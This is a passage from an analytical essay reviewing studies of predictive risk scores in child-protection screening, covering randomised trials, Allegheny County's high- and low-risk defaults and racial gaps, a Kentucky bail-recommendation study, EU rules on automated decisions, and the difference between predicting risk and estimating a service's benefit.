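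An average fall of 0.05 standard deviations across about 2,340 children adds up to a total reduction in harm of roughly 117 standard deviations. Suppose that moving an investigation from a safer child to a more endangered one prevents a full standard deviation of harm, which is more than twice the gap between fostered children and the rest. The teams would still have had to redirect about 117 of their roughly 700 investigations, or one in six. In the Douglas County recordings, researchers saw only two decisions change in 207 reports, although some of those teams had no score. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Douglas teams saw the score after reaching a preliminary decision, while the trial county's teams saw it before they deliberated. An earlier score can influence the discussion without anyone visibly changing their mind. Still, one in six is a lot of investigations to redirect,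 so it is worth waiting to see whether other counties get similar results.

Grimon and Mills estimated that investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores, regardless of workers' judgement, would have done no better than letting workers decide with the score in view. This held even on assumptions that favoured the model. They also looked at children who scored 20 and whom teams did not investigate. These children's later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams lacked the tool and about 0.1 above when they had it (p = 0.070 for the difference). Workers who could see the score seem to have picked out the high-scoring children in real danger without investigating more high-scoring children overall, which leaves less for a compulsory rule to add.

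Grimon and Mills acknowledge that seeing any score, high or low, might have prompted teams to think about the family's history. The trial cannot separate that effect from the effect of the number itself. The comparison group saw nothing in place of the score, so we don't know whether a one-paragraph summary of past reports would have worked as well. If it would have, agencies that prefer to hide the score might still get its benefits.

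### Supervisors in Northampton County

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, tested a score at a later stage, when supervisors decide which child-protection cases need closer scrutiny. Their trial covered 4,752 referrals of children over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors received the score with the standard case records.

Unlike the Colorado teams, these supervisors acted differently depending on the score. Access to the score increased both foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes. Their abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so we can't tell from it how many additional placements went with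 how many fewer reports.

That ratio matters because fewer reports don't necessarily mean that children are better off. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour might report, so extra placements would reduce new reports even if they didn't help the child. Services could increase reports, since they bring more professionals into the home, many of whom are legally required to report what they see. A reduction that came mainly from services is good news for nearly everyone. The value of extra placements depends on whether those children could have stayed safely at home, which a count of new reports cannot show.

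The Colorado trial gives another reason to interpret this outcome cautiously, since who makes a report depends a good deal on who is around the child. New reports from the police fell by an estimated 12.5% in the score group, while those from teachers and other education staff rose by 7.6%, though neither change was statistically significant.

### Two weaker tests of the score in screening meetings

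Douglas County's own trial, by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, has not settled whether children benefit, because the pandemic interrupted it and left it too small to detect effects on what later happened to them. According to Grimon and Mills, who discuss an early version of the study, teams with the score spent slightly less time on each report, and investigation rates changed somewhat.

The trial's design also blurred the comparison. The lottery in Douglas picked teams on particular days instead of households, so a family that was reported again could meet a team with the score one month and a team without it the next. Most reports there concern families who have been reported before. If half the teams had the score, a family that began in the comparison group and came back three times would have a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of meeting a team with the score at least once. By then, the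 family would have had nearly the same treatment as everyone else. The finding is therefore not evidence that the score failed.

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) relies on a technical accident rather than random assignment. A large county in the western United States launched a score for its screening teams in December 2021, but its computer system could display the score only in morning sessions, so afternoon teams worked without it. The data cover about 65,000 children between October 2020 and September 2023.

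Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score had modest effects. Teams investigated fewer low-risk reports but did not investigate more high-risk ones. The effects also faded over time, although supervisors increasingly consulted the tool. Staff may have learned what they could from the scores, or they may have stopped paying attention to them. Haim and Vaithianathan also suggest that the model may have become less accurate. The fading is hard to assess because none of the paper's tables shows the effect over time.

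The design has a serious problem. After the launch, morning teams sent 48% of reports for investigation and afternoon teams 37%. Taken at face value, this suggests that the score led to many *more* investigations. But the two sessions received different reports, because a call from a school at lunchtime and a call from a relative at night end up in different meetings. The usual remedy is a difference-in-differences comparison:

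effect = (morning after − morning before) − (afternoon after − afternoon before)

This method removes any lasting difference between the sessions. The paper's abstract says the researchers used it, but the limitations section says they could not, because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning from afternoon sessions throughout the period. Instead, they had to adjust statistically for the supervisor, the date and the type of report, which works only if those adjustments capture everything that distinguishes the sessions.

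In the most fully adjusted regression, tool use is associated with a chance of investigation about 9 percentage points lower for reports rated low risk, but the term that drives this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Use was voluntary, so supervisors may have consulted the tool for particular kinds of report. Some of the paper's results also contradict each other. According to the abstract, the score moved investigated families towards a less intrusive kind of assessment, but the fully adjusted regression links tool use to fewer such assessments of low-risk reports. One table associates the tool with fewer repeat reports within two years, and another with more. I would not base a policy on results that conflict in this way.

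### Did changing the colour change the decision?

The same paper's section "Effects of Recommendations" does not provide evidence on service recommendations, because the screen in this county named no services. It showed a number from 1 to 20, a colour from green to red, and one of five categories from "very low" to "very high". The county had not told staff what to do in any category, but Haim and Vaithianathan reasoned that teams might still treat a move from orange to red as advice to investigate.

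They tested this with a regression discontinuity design, the method other researchers used for Wisconsin's coloured lists. They looked for sudden jumps at the four boundaries between categories in two decisions: whether the team sent the report for any investigation, and whether it chose a formal investigation.

Both outcomes rose at the boundary between high and very high risk. Investigations unexpectedly fell at the boundary between very low and low risk, though a warmer colour should if anything make a team more worried. Haim and Vaithianathan found no effect at most of the other boundaries. Teams may plausibly treat red as a special signal, but the odd result at the bottom of the scale suggests that some of these jumps may be chance. The analysis covers only how a risk score is presented, so it can't show whether workers do better with a recommendation such as "offer subsidised child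 care" on the screen.

### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

The Allegheny studies compare the years before and after August 2016, when every screener got the tool at once. The county commissioned the first evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), from two Stanford researchers, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince. They examined whether the tool made screening more accurate while keeping the workload reasonable. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency took further action, and a decision to close a report as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. According to Grimon and Mills, the evaluation found that racial gaps in the agency's interventions narrowed, while the effect on children's welfare was less clear.

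The evaluation relied partly on an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and treats a departure from it after the launch as the tool's effect. The effect of a new manager or a change in the law at the same time would look the same. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes the methods as strong but less robust than a randomised trial.

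A later study had more data and focused on race. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, analysed 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019, leaving out those that the law requires the county to investigate. Write B for the share of reports involving Black children that the county investigated and W for the share involving White children, with 0 for before the launch and 1 for after. The estimated effect on the gap is

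(B₁ − W₁) − (B₀ − W₀)

Before the launch, reports about Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller (standard error 0.7). When Rittenhouse and colleagues compared reports with similar allegations and similar scores, the gap started at 6.4 points and shrank by 3.1.

Attributing these figures to the tool assumes that the gap would otherwise have followed its earlier trend. Rittenhouse and colleagues found trends in the preceding years consistent with that assumption. They also found that the overall gap fell sharply in the year of the launch and then widened again, though not to its earlier size. Fogliato and colleagues, using other methods on Allegheny's data, had found no change in racial gaps after the launch, so the result depends to some extent on the period and the comparison used.

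The racial gap in removals also narrowed. Before the launch, reports involving a Black child were 3.7 percentage points more likely to end with a child's removal within three months, and this gap fell by 1.9 points. To account for causes other than the score, the researchers subtracted the change in the gap among reports that the law requires the county to investigate, since those investigations never depended on the score. That left a reduction of 1.7 points, with a standard error of 0.9, which is significant only at the 10% level. This estimate requires the weaker assumption that, without the score, the gap would have changed equally in both kinds of report.

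A smaller gap is no benefit if the county achieved it by overlooking Black children in danger, so Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports that screeners closed but that still led to foster care within six months. These fell from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children and from 1.50% to 1.17% for White children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also became less common for both groups. They became more common among reports with compulsory investigations over the same period, so a general change in how investigators confirmed allegations is unlikely to explain that decline. None of these measures captures injuries, and foster care depends partly on the agency's own decisions, but the pattern is consistent with better screening.

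It is less clear that showing workers the number narrowed the gap. The gap narrowed most among reports with scores of 18 to 20, by 6 points or about two-thirds, and the reduction lasted in that group. But for most of those families, instead of a number, screeners see the county's high-risk label and its default decision to investigate. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that this rule plays an important part. Allegheny's best result is therefore mainly evidence for using a score to set a default, and less so for showing the score to workers.

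### Why the results differ

| Study | Who could see the score | Source of the comparison | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Screening teams | Lottery by household | Hospital visits |
| Baron and colleagues | Supervisors | Randomised access | Placements, services, new reports |
| Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman | Screening teams | Lottery by team and day | Discussion time, investigations |
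| Haim and Vaithianathan | Screening teams | Morning and afternoon sessions | Investigations and their type |
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | Call screeners | Before and after the launch | Further action, new reports |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Call screeners | Before and after the launch | Racial gaps in investigations and removals |

Some of the disagreement may come from what the people who saw the score could do. A screening team can only decide whether somebody visits, and the law or the allegation often determines that already. A supervisor with an open case can arrange help or press for a placement. Long-run risk is also more relevant to the decision Northampton's supervisors faced than to a single phone call, so as might be expected, their actions followed the score more closely.

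Group discussion may also matter, because someone on a team can point out that a high score reflects an old problem, which a supervisor working alone might miss. Grimon and Mills found signs that racial and other gaps narrowed more in larger teams. But the county did not assign team sizes at random, and the researchers could not show that team size changed the benefit to children's health.

Chance alone could produce much of the rest. The standard error on the Colorado harm index is 0.025. If the true effect is 0.05, a trial with that much noise will reach a p-value below 0.05 only about half the time, so an identical trial in a neighbouring county could easily find no significant effect. Trials that barely reach significance also tend to overestimate the effect, because the same true benefit with slightly worse luck would have produced a null result. A child-protection agency with a few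 thousand reports a year can't measure effects of this size quickly.

Several of these studies have ties to the tools' developers. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led development of the Colorado model, co-wrote both Haim's paper and Rittenhouse's. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), she also helped write the methodology report for the Allegheny tool, and one partnership of public and private funders paid for both that tool's development and its evaluation. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, the second author of Rittenhouse's paper, helped build the Los Angeles model. Grimon and Mills are not developers, but their trial belongs to a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead, and Vaithianathan's centre supplied the scores and the record of which households could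 have them.

Developers have the access and patience to get a county to run a trial at all, and Haim and Vaithianathan's lukewarm findings suggest that their involvement doesn't guarantee a favourable result. The Colorado hospital records are also a safeguard, because the developers had no access to them. Neither Vaithianathan nor Putnam-Hornstein is an author of Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo's Northampton study, so it is the more independent of the two randomised successes, though its main outcomes come from the agency's own files.

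## What changes when a label or default decision replaces the number?

Allegheny County's racial gap in investigations narrowed most among families for whom screeners usually see a label and a default decision instead of a number. The county's Department of Human Services wrote in April 2024 that the family's highest score and the children's ages determine which of three screens appears.

| Screen | When it appears | What the screener sees | Decision filled in |
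|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk protocol | Highest score 18 to 20, at least one child under 16 | A label, no number | Investigate |
| Low-risk protocol | Highest score 1 to 12, all children aged 7 or older | A label, no number | Do not investigate |
| No protocol | All other reports | A number from 1 to 20 | None |

The invented siblings from the teacher's call, aged five and nine, scored 17, so their screener would see the number and make the decision. If they had scored 18, the screener would see "high-risk protocol" with an investigation already selected. If they had scored 12, the screener would still see the number, because the five-year-old is too young for the low-risk protocol.

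The high-risk default is firmer than the low-risk one. A supervisor must explicitly approve closing a high-risk report, but Rittenhouse and colleagues note that nobody needs such approval to investigate a low-risk one. The county introduced the high-risk rule, originally called a "mandatory screen-in", with the tool in 2016 and added the low-risk protocol in November 2018. At first the protocol covered only families whose highest score was below 10 and whose children were all over 11, about 4% of reports. In October 2019 the county widened it to the present limits. Rittenhouse and colleagues' July 2026 paper lists no later change, although their data stop in 2019.

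### How often do supervisors overrule the default?

The county says that supervisors override the defaults "regularly". It cites a 2018 study by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory screen-ins. In the data that De-Arteaga and colleagues used to study the software fault, the county closed about a third of the reports with the label. Both figures are from the tool's early years, and the county's 2024 summary gives no newer ones.

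The Associated Press's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) reports that social workers disagreed with the tool's scores about a third of the time. This figure covers disagreement with scores in general, including scores that came with no default to override, so it measures something different from the two earlier figures, though it seems to agree with them.

Chouldechova and colleagues also had screeners rate each report from 1 to 3 on both risk and the severity of the threat to the child, then multiplied the two ratings. Screeners' decisions followed this product more closely than they followed the model's score. The researchers suspected that screeners distrusted the label partly because they did not know why the model had flagged a family.

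Supervisors let three-quarters of the defaults stand, but this doesn't show that the default caused those investigations, because the county was already investigating 58% of such reports before the tool existed.

### What the high-risk default seems to have done

Rittenhouse and colleagues divided reports into the score bands that the current protocols use and compared decisions before and after the launch. The tool raised investigation rates mainly in the top band, which covers scores of 18 to 20. After the launch, fewer of the reports that screeners closed in that band were followed by a foster care placement within six months. This measure changed little at lower scores, and the difference suggests that the high-risk rule caught some serious cases that screeners used to miss.

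The default also sent investigators to more families whose children did not enter care. The share of reports that led to such an investigation rose in the top band and fell in the other two. Some of these families may have received help that kept their children at home, so the extra investigations weren't necessarily wasted. But when Rittenhouse and colleagues counted investigations that confirmed no allegation, the share fell in every band. Whether the default produced more false alarms therefore depends on whether the county wanted investigations to find children who would enter care or allegations it could confirm.

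The researchers also looked at 29 screeners who had each handled at least 20 reports before the launch and 20 after it. Before the launch, several of them investigated Black families at much higher rates than White families. Afterwards, the racial gap varied much less from one screener to another.

The researchers compared Black and White children with the same likelihood of entering foster care within six months if left at home, to check whether the county was treating similar children differently. Before the launch, the county was about 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to investigate the Black children. Afterwards the gap was about 6 to 7 points, and it narrowed most in the top band. These are estimated ranges because screeners do not receive reports at random. An earlier, unpublished analysis by the tool's developers, which the county gave to the Associated Press, found no statistically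 significant effect on the gap in investigations.

The county introduced the score, the label and the default on the same day, so comparing the years before and after cannot separate their effects. Rittenhouse and colleagues warn that a tool without a binding default may have different effects. The western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied had coloured risk categories but no default, and investigations jumped at only some of the boundaries between colours.

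### Effort, records and blame

A default can change a decision even if it gives the worker no new information, because accepting it takes no effort. Overriding Allegheny's high-risk default requires extra paperwork and adds to a count of overrides that some staff felt pressure to keep low.

Workers may also fear blame. A high-risk label adds to the blame a screener could face if she closes a report and the child is later injured, because she will have to explain to an inquiry why she ignored a warning. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Allegheny's screeners normally learn what happened to a family only in the rare cases when a child dies or nearly dies. This makes the fear one-sided, since screeners almost never find out that an investigation was needless.

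McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, turn this into a mathematical model. A worker chooses between a safe action and a risky one, and both the worker and the agency want to avoid two kinds of mistake. In hotline screening, the safe action is to investigate and the risky action is to close the report. Let a be the cost of investigating a family that did not need it, and b the cost of closing a report about a child in danger. If p is the worker's estimate of the chance that the child is in danger, investigating is better when

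p > a / (a + b)

Now suppose that the screen recommends an investigation, and that the worker suffers an extra personal cost d if she closes the report and turns out to be wrong. She will then investigate when

p > a / (a + b + d)

If missing a child in danger is nine times as bad as a needless investigation (a = 1, b = 9), a worker without a recommendation investigates when the chance of danger is above 10%. If a label recommends investigating, and wrongly defying it adds a penalty of 10, her threshold drops to 5%.

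Suppose the worker, after considering the label and everything else she knows, estimates that the children in each of 100 families have a 7% chance of being in danger. Closing all 100 reports would miss 7 children, a loss of 7 × 9 = 63. Investigating them all would produce 93 needless visits, a loss of 93. By the agency's values, closing the reports would be better. But the worker also counts her own extra loss, which raises the total for closing them to 7 × 19 = 133, so she investigates. She has followed the label without being persuaded by it, and what she knew about the families has made no difference.

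A recommendation to close a report has the opposite effect. If a worker who investigates against this advice and finds nothing faces an extra penalty of 1, her threshold for investigating rises from 10% to 2/11, or about 18%. In Allegheny this penalty is probably small, since nobody has to approve the decision.

McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the worker and the agency agree about how bad each mistake is, apart from the worker's added penalty for defying the advice. If they disagree, that penalty can help. Suppose a worker thinks a missed child is only four times as bad as a needless visit. She would investigate when the risk is above 20%, but the agency's threshold is 10%. An extra penalty of 5 for defying the label lowers her threshold to 1 / (1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. Much of the argument over defaults depends on whether an agency thinks its staff already weigh the two mistakes correctly.

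McLaughlin and Spiess propose giving a recommendation less often when workers have something to lose by going against it. In Allegheny, this would mean raising the score at which the high-risk label appears. They also suggest a third output, "don't know", for cases in which the algorithm's prediction doesn't clearly favor either decision. The worker would then know that the risk is somewhere in the middle and be free to act on what she knows about the case.

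Allegheny's screens partly follow this advice, since they recommend an action only at the two ends of the scale. In between, they show a number, and McLaughlin and Spiess argue that workers may read a risk score as a recommendation. A screener who sees 17, and knows that 18 would have brought up a default to investigate, may well feel that she has been told what to do. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, an agency could do better by withholding uninformative scores in borderline cases, which are roughly the cases where Allegheny shows the number.

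The Colorado trial is a reason to be cautious about that advice. Nearly all the benefit that Grimon and Mills found was in difficult reports, and it came from letting teams see the score. McLaughlin and Spiess's paper is theoretical, so it does not measure how large a downside real workers face when they defy a recommendation.

### Kentucky's bail judges

Measuring that downside requires a place where staff already had the prediction before they began receiving a recommendation based on it. Albright (2025) found one in Kentucky, described in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. The state has used a formula to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*.

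Within 24 hours of a person's arrival in jail, a court officer phoned a judge to describe the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer had added up points for things like missed court dates and pending cases. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The judge heard the risk category but not the points, and decided within minutes whether the defendant had to put up money to be released.

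From 8 June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The risk formula stayed the same. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give the officer a reason, and "flight risk" was enough.

Albright compared about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones, from a starting level of 31%. Judges could already hear the risk category, so the increase suggests that the recommendation did more than pass on a prediction.

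Some of that rise may have had another cause. The law also required judges to consider the risk category, which some had previously ignored. To separate the two, Albright looked at defendants just on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 points more likely to be released without money bail. But they were already 6.5 points more likely before it, because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" and because fewer of these defendants had earlier felony convictions. The difference is the estimated effect of the recommendation:

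12.7 − 6.5 = 6.2 percentage points

This estimate is still too high if some judges were hearing the category for the first time. The line between low and moderate risk allows a correction because the category changes there but the recommendation does not. Crossing that line changed decisions by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. The ratio, 0.80, suggests that judges had used the category in about 80% of cases before they had to. With this correction, Albright estimates the recommendation's own effect at 4.6 to 6.2 points. Since 16% of defendants just above the line were released without money bail, this is an increase of 30 to 40%.

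She also examined people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could tell without a formula that these people were low risk, yet the share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright thinks the recommendation made judges less afraid of blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to the legislature. Her theory differs slightly from McLaughlin and Spiess's, in which a worker faces an extra penalty for a mistake made by going against the advice. In hers, a judge faces a smaller penalty for a mistake made by following it.

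The data fit that explanation but do not prove it, because nobody measured what the judges feared. The judges may have followed the state law because they saw it as a legitimate instruction about how lenient to be, rather than to protect themselves. The data also include fewer than three months of cases from before the law, which makes the earlier estimates imprecise. In December 2025, Albright listed the paper as under revision for a journal.

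Two other studies she describes also suggest that recommendations affect decisions. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) used errors in calculating recommended sentences under American sentencing guidelines, and found that a wrongly high or low recommendation changed the sentence. Hausman (2024) found that releases by US immigration authorities fell by half after their software stopped recommending release, though the software's predictions changed at the same time.

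Even when a recommendation changes many decisions, judges may still often reject it. Adding Albright's 15 points to the starting level of 31% gives about 46%, so judges still demanded money in more than half of the cases where the state recommended against it. The American Constitution Society (2018) looked at reforms in Kentucky and Virginia and found that they had little or no effect on how many people were locked up, and that how closely judges followed the tools varied enormously. The two findings are compatible because some defendants released without money bail may have been able to pay it, and would have gone home anyway.

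Following recommendations more often would not necessarily have been bad. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* summarises research on bail decisions in an American city between 2016 and 2020, where judges could override a release recommendation. Only a small fraction of the judges did better than the algorithm.

### Do courts and job centres resemble casework?

A bail judge and a hotline screener both have a few minutes and a partial account from somebody on the phone to decide whether to intervene or leave a person alone. In both jobs, failing to intervene is the mistake that ends up in the newspaper.

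Kentucky is a poor guide to Allegheny's high-risk default. Kentucky's recommendation protected judges from blame for the choice they were afraid to make. The equivalent in child protection is the low-risk protocol, which protects a screener from blame for closing a report. The high-risk default favors investigating, which fear already leads screeners to do. Its effect may be smaller than in Kentucky, if frightened screeners would have investigated anyway, or larger, because closing the report now also means going against a warning. Kentucky's results don't show which. Overriding was also easier in Kentucky, where a judge needed to give only two words and didn't need a supervisor.

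Sweden's public employment service has a decision-support tool that gives staff a yes-or-no result about a jobseeker instead of a probability. A wrong "no" may keep someone out of a useful programme, but it rarely leads to an inquiry, so in job centres blame should influence staff less than effort and office rules do. Staff also can't tell from the result whether a jobseeker narrowly missed the cut-off or was nowhere near it. An employment officer who has just met the person and thinks the result is wrong would want to know this before deciding whether to challenge it.

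The effect of a recommendation also depends on whether the amount of help available is fixed. Albright contrasts bail, where a recommendation can change how many people are released, with housing for homeless people, where the number of places is fixed and a score can change only who gets them. A training programme with a set number of places is like housing, while child-protection investigations are more like bail, because a lower threshold sends investigators to more families.

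### The case for hiding the number

A number from 1 to 20 looks more exact than it is. The scale is somewhat arbitrary. According to the ACLU audit, Chouldechova and colleagues, one of whom led the tool's development, called the choice of twenty groups "not a principled decision". A screener who sees 18 for one family and 19 for another may think the difference is meaningful, even though a small change in the records could have reversed the order. Showing the same label for both families, without the numbers, would remove that apparent difference.

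Hiding the number may also prevent anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards the first figure they see. Douglas County's staff worried about this when they asked to discuss a report before seeing the score. But a label can also anchor people, and "High-risk protocol" with the decision already selected is a much stronger anchor than a score of 18. The risk of anchoring is therefore a reason to withhold the result until the worker has formed a view, but only a weak reason to replace the number with a label.

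The strongest reason to keep the score secret is that it could bias the people who meet the family later. An investigator who knew that a family had scored 20 might read an untidy kitchen as neglect, and the resulting removal would seem to confirm the score. Keeping the number out of the file makes this less likely. Allegheny's investigators never see the score, and they have little chance to hear about it because they work in regional offices while the screeners work in a central one.

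The separation isn't complete, since every investigator knows that somebody thought the family worth a visit. It also has a drawback for workers who can't see the tool. Nico'Lee Biddle, a former foster-care placement specialist in Allegheny, told the Associated Press that she could see the original report and the decision but was "never able to see the actual tool". She said that when she asked why a family had been referred, officials asked what that had to do with the present.

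### What the label leaves out

The high-risk label covers scores of 18, 19 and 20. In Grimon and Mills's trial county, the predicted chance of foster care rises fastest at the top of the scale. If the same is true in Allegheny, a supervisor who sees only the label when asked to approve an override cannot tell a family that barely qualified from one with a much higher predicted risk. The low-risk label loses less information, because the predicted chance of foster care changes slowly at the bottom of the scale. An agency could keep the label for the screener and still show the number to the supervisor when someone requests an override.

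A label also hides a policy choice. Kentucky's cut-off of 14 points put 90% of defendants in the groups that the state wanted released without money bail, although judges had been releasing only 32% of all defendants that way. Albright calculates that a cut-off of about 4 points would have matched the judges' existing practice. The formula was the same either way, so choosing 14 was a decision to be more lenient, and a judge would not have learned that from the phrase "moderate risk".

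The same is true of Allegheny's changes to the low-risk protocol. If two siblings aged eight and ten had a highest score of 12 in September 2019, the screener would have seen the number and made the decision. Two months later, the screener would have seen a low-risk label and a default to close the report, even though nothing about the children had changed.

The ACLU argues that choices like this are policy, and that developers and officials make them without meaningful democratic oversight. It has a point, particularly because Black households are more likely to get the high-risk label. But Allegheny publishes the cut-offs behind its labels, so anyone can object to them. When workers see only a number, each of them applies a private threshold that nobody can inspect, and the variation among Allegheny's screeners before 2016 suggests how unequal the results can be. The weakness of the county's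 arrangement is that the screen doesn't show workers that "high risk" means a score of 18 or more, or that the county chose that cut-off.

### Can a family find out its score?

Families in Allegheny are in a worse position than the workers. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that neither families nor their lawyers are allowed to know the score, so they cannot tell what part it played in an investigation. Robin Frank, a lawyer who represents parents in Pittsburgh, said clients asked whether the county was watching them because they had used public assistance, and she could not answer. In one case, a judge demanded to know a family's score, and the county resisted, saying it did not want the number to influence the proceedings.

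That reason is consistent with keeping the score from investigators. A judge deciding whether to remove a child should look at the evidence about the child, and it would be odd to show that judge a prediction that a judge will remove the child. The same reason is weaker when used to refuse to tell the parents the score after the case has ended.

Another reason came from Erin Dalton, who directs the county's human services department and feared that parents who knew their score might stop seeking services they needed. That could well happen, because the model uses records of mental-health and addiction treatment. But families can guess that the county uses these records without seeing a score, as Frank's clients did. Bruce Noel, who oversees the call screeners, was torn about disclosure because the tool is so complicated.

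In Colorado, by contrast, Larimer County was then testing its tool and planned to share scores with families if it went ahead with the tool. One of its managers called withholding scores unethical. Douglas County, also in Colorado, said it would give a score to any family that asked. Oregon did not share the scores from its statewide screening tool.

A score by itself would not give parents much to argue with. The ACLU points out that the Allegheny model relies on facts that families cannot change, such as past contact with public agencies, so a parent who learned of a score of 19 could not lower it. A parent can challenge a wrong record, the inclusion of a relative who should not have been counted, or an error in the calculation. During the county's software fault, some families had scores that were too high, and they had no way to find out because of the secrecy. A list of the records used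 would help parents challenge such errors more than the score would.

### What European law requires

European law has begun to address both workers who follow a score and people who never see it. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving their SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the agency gave only a general outline. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

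The EU's data-protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, so an organisation cannot avoid the rule just by having a person make the final decision. The regulation still permits these automated decisions in some cases, such as where national law authorises them with suitable safeguards.

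The ruling concerned credit, and it did not set an override rate at which a person's involvement counts as meaningful. A default that supervisors change in a quarter of cases would be harder to challenge than one that staff almost never change. Replacing the number with a yes-or-no result would not help an agency much, because the result still comes from the score and gives staff less reason to depart from it.

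The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services. Article 14 requires designs that let overseers stay aware of automation bias and disregard or reverse a system's output. Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by a decision ask for a clear explanation of its main elements and the system's role in it. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not name child-protection screening, so a European agency with a tool like Allegheny's would have to work out whether the tool falls under one of the broader headings.

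Neither article obliges an agency to show caseworkers a number. An agency could keep the score from its investigators and still explain to parents how it was used, though Allegheny does not give parents that explanation. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties for systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a separate chapter of the Act but covers only high-risk systems, so it's unclear how far anyone can use it before then.

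## Can a risk score say which service a family needs?

The two invented siblings with a score of 17 may need child care, treatment for a parent's addiction, or something the county does not offer. Their score, and any label or default built on it, estimates how likely they are to enter foster care. To recommend a service, the agency also has to know how much the service would lower that chance for their family.

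### Risk and benefit

Let x stand for what the agency knows about a family, such as the children's ages and the number of earlier referrals. Let Y(0) be 1 if a child would enter foster care within two years without the service and 0 otherwise, and let Y(1) be the same thing with the service. Then

risk: r(x) = P(Y(0) = 1 | x)

treatment effect: τ(x) = P(Y(0) = 1 | x) − P(Y(1) = 1 | x)

P means "the probability that", and the vertical bar means "among families with these characteristics". The service prevents placements if τ is positive and causes them if τ is negative, which could happen if a home visitor reports problems that nobody would otherwise have seen. Each family either gets the service or doesn't, so nobody observes both outcomes for the same family.

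Take a home-visiting service and two types of family, with invented figures.

| Family | Risk without the service | Risk with it | Placements prevented per 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 40% | 38% | 2 |
| Type B | 15% | 7% | 8 |

An agency with 100 places that chooses families by risk will give every place to type A families and prevent 2 placements. If it chooses by benefit, it will give every place to type B families and prevent 8. Perhaps the type A parents have addictions that a visitor can't treat, while the type B parents are isolated and inexperienced, problems a visitor can help with. The risk score in this example is perfectly accurate, so a better predictive model wouldn't help.

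If the service instead prevents a fifth of placements in both groups, type A's risk falls from 40% to 32% and type B's from 15% to 12%. Giving the service to 100 families then prevents 8 placements if they are type A, or 3 if they are type B. The agency can use the risk score to choose between them without knowing the size of the benefit. A risk score is enough whenever the families at higher risk also gain more.

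A family's risk of placement sets an upper limit on how much a service can reduce that risk. If the risk is 1%, no service can reduce it by more than one percentage point. A family with a 40% risk has more room to improve, but that doesn't mean it will usually benefit more. A risk score is therefore more useful for identifying families for whom an expensive service would prevent few placements than for choosing among the rest.

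Real scores have a further problem, which is that they don't quite estimate r(x), because some of the families in the old records received help. If a share s of the families with characteristics x received the service, and those who did were otherwise like those who did not, the model learns

recorded risk = r(x) − s × τ(x)

The service might lower the risk for type C families from 40% to 10%. If the agency has always given them the service, its records show a risk of 10%, and the model will rank them below type B. If the agency then used the score to decide who gets the service, it would take the service away from the families who benefit most from it.

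### When is a prediction enough?

The best-known defence of using predictions alone comes from Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*. They compare a policymaker who must decide whether to pay for a rain dance with one who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The first needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. The second only needs a forecast, because an umbrella has no effect on the weather. In symbols, if a is the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, then

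dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a)

The first term is the direct value of the action. For an umbrella, that value depends on whether it rains, so the policymaker has to predict Y. The second term is the value of any change the action causes in Y, and estimating it requires knowledge of cause and effect. The second term is zero for an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect the rain, while the first is zero for a rain dance, because the dance is useful only if it brings rain.

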